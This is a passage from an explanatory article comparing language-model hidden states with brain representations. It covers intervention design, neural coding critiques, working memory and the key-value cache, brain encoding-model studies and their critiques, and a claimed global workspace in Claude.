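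The claim should also predict a particular change, because almost any damage to the state could make "cloth" less likely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance (changing a component affects the behavior) from causal role (what the component does). To find the role, a researcher needs an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the researcher replaces the state for "ta" + "ble" with the state for "ca" + "ble". If later layers use only the part of speech, the prediction should hardly change, because both words are nouns. If they use the word itself, "cloth" should become less likely and "car" more likely.

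If an intervention changes nothing, the researcher should check that it worked before concluding that the model doesn't use the information. A new probe, trained on the altered states, can show whether the information is still there. The model may also use the information in layers before the intervention, or later components may partly compensate for an ablation, as Hu and colleagues point out.

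If the output changes as predicted, the researcher still has to rule out an artificial effect. The altered states should be about as close to natural states as natural states are to one another, and random changes of the same size should not produce the same result. Any fitted direction or map should work on words not used to fit it, and should fail on a model with random weights.

Finally, the experiment should include several models trained from different starting weights. Most of the bracket models located the matching bracket in the second layer, but one model with similar accuracy did so in the first. A researcher who studied only that model and blocked attention only in its second layer could have concluded that attention to the matching bracket didn't matter.

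## How hidden states compare with representation in brains

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a system uses the information they can decode from it. This dispute is older than language models and bears on what comparing hidden states with brain activity could establish.

### Neural codes and their critics

Neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes a stimulus when its activity varies systematically with that stimulus. Suppose a neuron in an animal's visual cortex fires 20 times a second when the animal sees a vertical bar and 5 times a second when it sees a horizontal one. An experimenter can then tell which bar the animal saw by counting how often the neuron fires. Researchers use probes to make the same kind of inference from a hidden state.

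In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects that a neural code may be readable only to the experimenter. A neuron that responds to a bar's orientation also responds to other things, such as brightness. If a very bright horizontal bar and a dimmer bar at another orientation both produce 20 spikes a second, the spike count reveals the orientation only to someone who knows the brightness. Other neurons might supply that information, so the objection doesn't rule out every neural code, but it does mean that a theory of a code has to explain how other neurons could read it.

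Brette also argues that spikes are events with effects in a network full of loops, so it is misleading to describe them as messages passed from the world to a reader. This second objection is weaker for a transformer, because information at each position travels in one direction, from the embedding to the output.

An experiment on human vision suggests that the brain doesn't use all the information researchers can decode from its activity. Hu and colleagues cite the study in their proposals for interpretability research, which draw on the history of neuroscience. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

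Researchers also disagree about the level at which to explain thought. *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (Barack and Krakauer, 2021) contrasts two approaches, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. A Sherringtonian explanation traces signals through particular neurons and their connections. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the activity of a whole population as a point in a space with, for example, one dimension per neuron. A computation is a movement within this space or a transformation from one space to another. Barack and Krakauer favor the Hopfieldian view and regard the details of particular neurons as secondary. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that fits this view, in which researchers could still decode information about a task from a population in the prefrontal cortex even after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it.

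Interpretability research is similarly divided between tracing circuits of attention heads and following the hidden state through its space, as Fernando and Guitchounts did. Neither approach belongs to only one side of the debate about storage and process. In a Hopfield network, for example, a memory is a pattern of activity that the network returns to after a small disturbance, so the network stores the memory through a process.

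### Three accounts of working memory

Working memory is the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. Suppose someone hears the word "table" and has to repeat it three seconds later. The sound has gone, so something in the brain has to bridge the gap. Neuroscientists have proposed three main mechanisms:

- Neurons that represent the word keep one another firing through recurrent connections, which form loops. The same pattern of activity lasts for the whole delay.
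- The pattern changes during the delay, and each pattern leads to the next. The word remains decodable, but the best decoder at one second may fail at three.
- Hearing the word briefly changes the strength of some synapses, the connections between neurons. The neurons can then fall silent until a cue reactivates the word.

Sustained firing most resembles stored content, because whatever reads the activity could use the same code throughout the delay. The second account resembles the process view. Researchers can distinguish the two by training a decoder on activity from one moment and testing it on another, much as one could train a probe at layer 2 and test it at layer 20. The two mechanisms can also occur together.

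Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows how researchers can test what maintains a memory. While the mice waited to respond, Li and colleagues (2016) studied a brain region that prepares movements. Activity in both hemispheres predicted the coming movement. After the researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but after they silenced it in both, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay. The memory seems to have depended on continuing activity, which each hemisphere could restore in the other. If a synaptic trace could restart the pattern by itself, it should have done so after both hemispheres were silenced, though it may have needed a cue.

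### Synaptic memory and the key-value cache

The third account has the closest parallel in a transformer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares silent synaptic memory with attention, since in both cases a cue can bring back content that no current activity maintains. The paper also notes a known mathematical relationship between them, which is easiest to see with the softmax and the scaling left out. If $q$ is the current query, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value from position $j$, attention then gives

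$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\,v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)q = Mq$$

The matrix $M$ works like a set of synapses. Each new token adds $v_j k_j^\top$ to it, so an entry grows when the corresponding numbers in the key and the value are both large. This resembles Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. The query acts as the retrieval cue.

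But the comparison fails in several ways for an ordinary cache. The matrix $M$ adds all its items together, whereas a cache keeps a separate key and value for every position. If two keys of length one have a dot product of 0.6, reading $M$ with the first key returns the first value plus 0.6 of the second. A softmax can separate the two values much better. With scores of 10 and 6, for example, it gives the first value about 98% of the weight.

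Synaptic changes of this kind also fade. If each step multiplied $M$ by 0.9 before adding a new item, an item from 20 steps earlier would have about 12% of its original strength. A cached key doesn't weaken with age, although the model may give it less attention. The cache also grows with the text, while a brain has to reuse the same synapses for new items. Models that replace part of the cache with a fixed-size state are closer to the synaptic account in this respect.

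Human working memory has a small capacity and degrades within seconds, so people must actively maintain what they will need. A language model can drop a concept from its current hidden state and retrieve it later from an earlier position. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest that the content of a model's hidden states may change more abruptly from token to token than the content of human thought does from moment to moment.

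### Predicting brain activity from hidden states

To compare a language model with a brain directly, researchers give both the same text or speech and fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain recordings from hidden states. For the hidden state $h_l(w)$ at word $w$ and layer $l$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_{\tau}(w) = \beta \cdot P_l h_l(w) + b$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\tau}(w)$ is the predicted signal at time $\tau$ relative to the start of the word. The matrix $P_l$ reduces the hidden state to fewer dimensions, and training adjusts only $\beta$ and $b$. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded signals on held-out words.

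Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used this method to test whether later layers correspond to later brain activity. Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven had electrodes in the areas of interest. For each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, the researchers reduced the hidden states to 50 dimensions and fitted a separate regression for each electrode at each of 161 time lags, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after.

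They then found the lag at which each layer's score peaked. In three of the four areas, deeper layers peaked later. The table gives the rank correlation between layer number and peak lag for words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly:

| Brain area | Electrodes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
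| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

The Pearson correlations in the last three areas were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.93. In the temporal pole, the peak for the first layer came about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the peak for the last layer came about 400 milliseconds after. A peak before the word could reflect the listener's prediction or information left over from earlier words. Goldstein and colleagues also found the pattern with Llama 2 and for words that GPT2-XL did not predict.

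Layer 22, close to the middle, predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus better than any other single layer, and other studies also find that middle layers predict brain activity best. This is probably because middle layers contain the most information about a word's meaning in context, as Lad and colleagues' word-sense probes suggested. But Goldstein and colleagues found that early and late layers predicted part of the brain signal that layer 22 did not.

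The shift from one token to the next could also explain the timing result. If early layers represented the previous word, late layers the current one and middle layers a blend, deeper layers would match later brain activity simply because the words came in that order. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues blended the first and last layers to make 10,000 sets of substitute middle layers. The real layers showed a significantly stronger correlation between depth and time than the blends did. This rules out a simple blend, though a model could still move from one word to the next along a less direct path.

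The 48 layers also provide weaker statistical evidence than 48 independent observations would. Each layer changes the hidden state only slightly, so neighboring layers have similar states and their scores will tend to peak at similar times. A test that treats the layers as independent overstates the certainty of the result. Goldstein and colleagues also report a more suitable analysis, using a statistical model that allows the effect of depth to differ between electrodes and patients. The effect remained significant in that analysis.

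### Whether the order holds in other models

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing result on 22 models. Three people listened to 10 hours of audiobooks while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. The regression ran in the other direction, predicting hidden states from brain signals, for nine layers of each model.

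Averaged over nine models of different designs, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it best matched brain activity was 0.99. GPT2-XL had the lowest, at 0.85. Untrained versions did not show the pattern, which suggests it depends on what models learn. The recurrent models Mamba and RecurrentGemma also showed it, so it did not depend on attention over all earlier positions.

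The correlation increased with model size and context length. In the Pythia family, where only model size varied, it rose from 0.44 for a model with 14 million parameters to 0.96 for one with 12 billion. The lower value was not significant with nine layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation rose from 0.19 without any earlier words to 0.93 with a context of 1,000 words. Word predictability had no significant effect, so shared next-word prediction alone doesn't seem to explain the match.

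Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models follow a similar computational path, but their evidence shows only that information becomes decodable in a similar order in both. Any system that recognizes a word before relating it to its context might show this order, whatever its mechanism. The study had three participants, and the researchers averaged their data to reduce noise, so it can't show how much the pattern varies between people.

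Although the order is similar, Goldstein and colleagues point out that a transformer carries out the sequence over a stack of different layers, while they found the corresponding sequence over time within a single brain area. They suggest that a recurrent network, which applies the same connections repeatedly, may be a better model of such an area.

### Simpler explanations of the scores

A high encoding score doesn't identify which information in the hidden state produced it. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the data behind an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, in which GPT2-XL scored highest of 43 models. They focused on recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Participants read short passages, and the scanner took one image after each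 sentence.

The earlier study assigned sentences to training and test sets at random. Brain signals from neighboring sentences are similar regardless of content, so if the second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set, a regression can predict the response to the third from the responses to those two. To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no linguistic information. It gave each passage its own pattern and made nearby sentences within a passage similar. With random assignment, this model predicted the brain signals better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

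The way the data were divided also changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored highest. The early and late layers scored highest with random assignment, but the middle layers did when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set.

They then looked for the simplest features that could replace the hidden states. In this dataset, a sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for everything that an untrained GPT2-XL explained. An untrained network can encode length because the activation function in its first MLP turns inputs with a mean of zero into outputs with a positive mean. The researchers added up the states of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences gave larger totals. For the trained model, length, position and a fixed vector for each word explained most of the score. Word senses and sentence structure added a little.

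In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), three of the same researchers (Hadidi, Feghhi and Song) and their colleagues extended the criticism to more models, methods and recordings. They found that position and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) could predict brain activity about as well as trained language models did on the datasets they examined. They added that many studies avoid these problems.

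*Open reviews* (2025), on the website of Goldstein study co-author Samuel Nastase, accepts that random assignment is a mistake with this kind of data but says the affected results come from "a particular thread of papers". That seems fair for the timing results. Word rate or sentence position could raise the scores of many layers, but it is less obvious how either would make each deeper layer's score peak later.

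Other replies defend the scores themselves. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) finds that the similarity between hidden states and fMRI responses remains after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity, and that it is specific to models trained on human language. These findings make it less likely that the match comes from the number of dimensions in the vectors or from a property that all trained networks share. But they don't show on their own whether it comes from sentence meaning or from simpler properties of human language.

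*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modeling the same texts well. These models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving syntax and meaning, and the paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A narrower explanation is that both the brain recordings and the tasks depend on features such as word meaning. Training that suppresses those features would then worsen both brain prediction and task performance, even if resembling a brain had no benefit of its own.

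Matching one brain region at a time is also an easy test. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of vision models, adds the requirement that a model matching one region should be as similar to the other regions as that region is. The patterns of similarity between regions were stable across people, but even models with top scores on single regions often failed to reproduce them.

### A global workspace in a language model

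Another approach compares the functions of parts of a hidden state with the functions of brain activity. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialized processors that work mostly in parallel and without awareness. The theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. "Accessible" here means available for report, reasoning and control of action, which leaves open whether there is any subjective experience.

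In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed that the directions found by the Jacobian lens form such a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the states that combine a few of these directions the J-space. Some of their evidence comes from swaps like the one between "spider" and "ant". In another swap, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency, so a single representation supplied several later computations.

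Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the claim. In one of them, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, find many similarities but also important differences:

| Property of the workspace in the theory | Evidence in the model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Its contents can be reported | The lens selects directions that make the model say a word | Yes, but by design |
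| Many processes can use the same content | One swap changes the answers to several kinds of question | Yes |
| It serves deliberate reasoning rather than routine processing | Suppressing it harms reasoning in several steps but not classification | Largely |
| It holds little at once | About six unrelated words across its layers | Partly |
| Content enters suddenly | Ambiguous inputs settle on one interpretation | Doubtful |
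| Separate specialized processors supply it | No clearly separate processors found | Missing |
| Recurrent loops sustain it | Each token passes through the layers once | Mostly missing |

Experimental evidence also supports the analogy with broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to lens directions as to random ones. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that most selectively copied lens directions between positions. When the researchers inserted a concept, the model reported it 54% of the time. Removing the selective heads reduced that rate to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

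Capacity is harder to compare because several lens directions can belong to one idea. About 25 directions are active at a time, while Dehaene and Naccache give a figure of three or four items for human working memory. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six earlier words appeared in the lens readings at a time, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words shared a category, the readings included nearly all 80 words on the list, even ones the model had not yet read, which suggests that the model was representing the category rather than recalling each word. A word that disappears from the readings is still in the cache, so the limit of about six words applies to what is active at a position, not to what the model can retrieve.

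Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test of whether the J-space helps link events separated by a delay. In a version for Claude, the first word of each sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results suggest that suppressing the J-space impairs Claude's prediction of the last word when other words come in between, but not when the two words are adjacent. This resembles the role of conscious access in linking events across a delay, but the results come from one task.

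### Sudden entry and recurrent loops

Dehaene and Naccache call entry into the brain's workspace "ignition". Activity abruptly amplifies itself about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus and spreads to many areas, where it lasts for some time. A stimulus just too weak for awareness produces only a brief local response, and one exactly at the threshold can produce either outcome.

When Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names, the later layers mostly settled on one country, which partly parallels what happens in brains. They ran this experiment after reading a first draft of the commentary. Dehaene and Naccache welcome the result but still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

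A transformer can produce a sharp switch without the kind of self-amplification that Dehaene and Naccache describe. Suppose each layer multiplies the distance between a blend and the tipping point by 1.3, up to some limit. After ten layers, a small difference is almost 14 times as large, so the later states will mostly be at one extreme or the other, even though no layer has sent anything back to an earlier one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model that accepts images the same picture at increasing contrast. The J-space should switch on abruptly, while earlier layers should respond more strongly as the contrast increases. They also expect that holding one concept should make it harder for another to enter. Gurnee and colleagues found some interference between arithmetic and holding a second concept, but it was moderate.

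A clearer difference is that transformers lack recurrent loops. A stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as it has layers, because successive layers can do the same computation. To continue longer, the model has to produce a token and use it as the next input. Gurnee and colleagues suggest treating this as part of how the workspace operates. However, this loop carries little information, because one token specifies far less than a hidden state does. Human thought can continue over many cycles without being put into words.

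Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is not a fully independent test, because they discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was in progress and the theory being compared is their own. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a workspace implies subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache think Claude has many of the functional ingredients of consciousness, but cite its lack of a body and of lasting memories as reasons for caution.

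### Time, noise, learning and copying

Neurons change in continuous time, and their activity fades unless something maintains it. A simple model of a neuron's activity $x$ is

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + I(t)$$

where $I(t)$ is its input and $\tau$ is a time constant, often in the range of tens of milliseconds. Without input, less than 1% of the activity remains after five time constants. If a pattern of firing lasts for several seconds in a brain, something must therefore be maintaining it. A direction in a residual stream can last simply because no later layer cancels it.

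Brain activity varies when the same stimulus is repeated, so a neural code has to tolerate that noise to be useful. A transformer with frozen weights computes the same hidden states each time it receives the same text, apart from small rounding differences. (The random choice of a token comes after the last hidden state.) SIPIT relies on this precision to recover prompts from hidden states, but a brain could not use differences that small if they were well below its noise.

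Brains and transformers also differ in how they learn. Experience changes the synapses that a brain uses to process later experiences, so the same connections take part in both memory and computation. As Dehaene and Naccache point out, a conversation doesn't normally change a language model's weights. A new fact from a user is therefore lost once the text and the cache are gone, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

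Researchers can copy a hidden state exactly, which makes activation patching and concept swaps possible. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments that replace one concept with another as a dream for neuroscientists. Exact copying also makes a model's memory unlike a person's. A service can copy the cache from a conversation and continue the conversation in two different ways from the same point, with neither continuation affecting the other.
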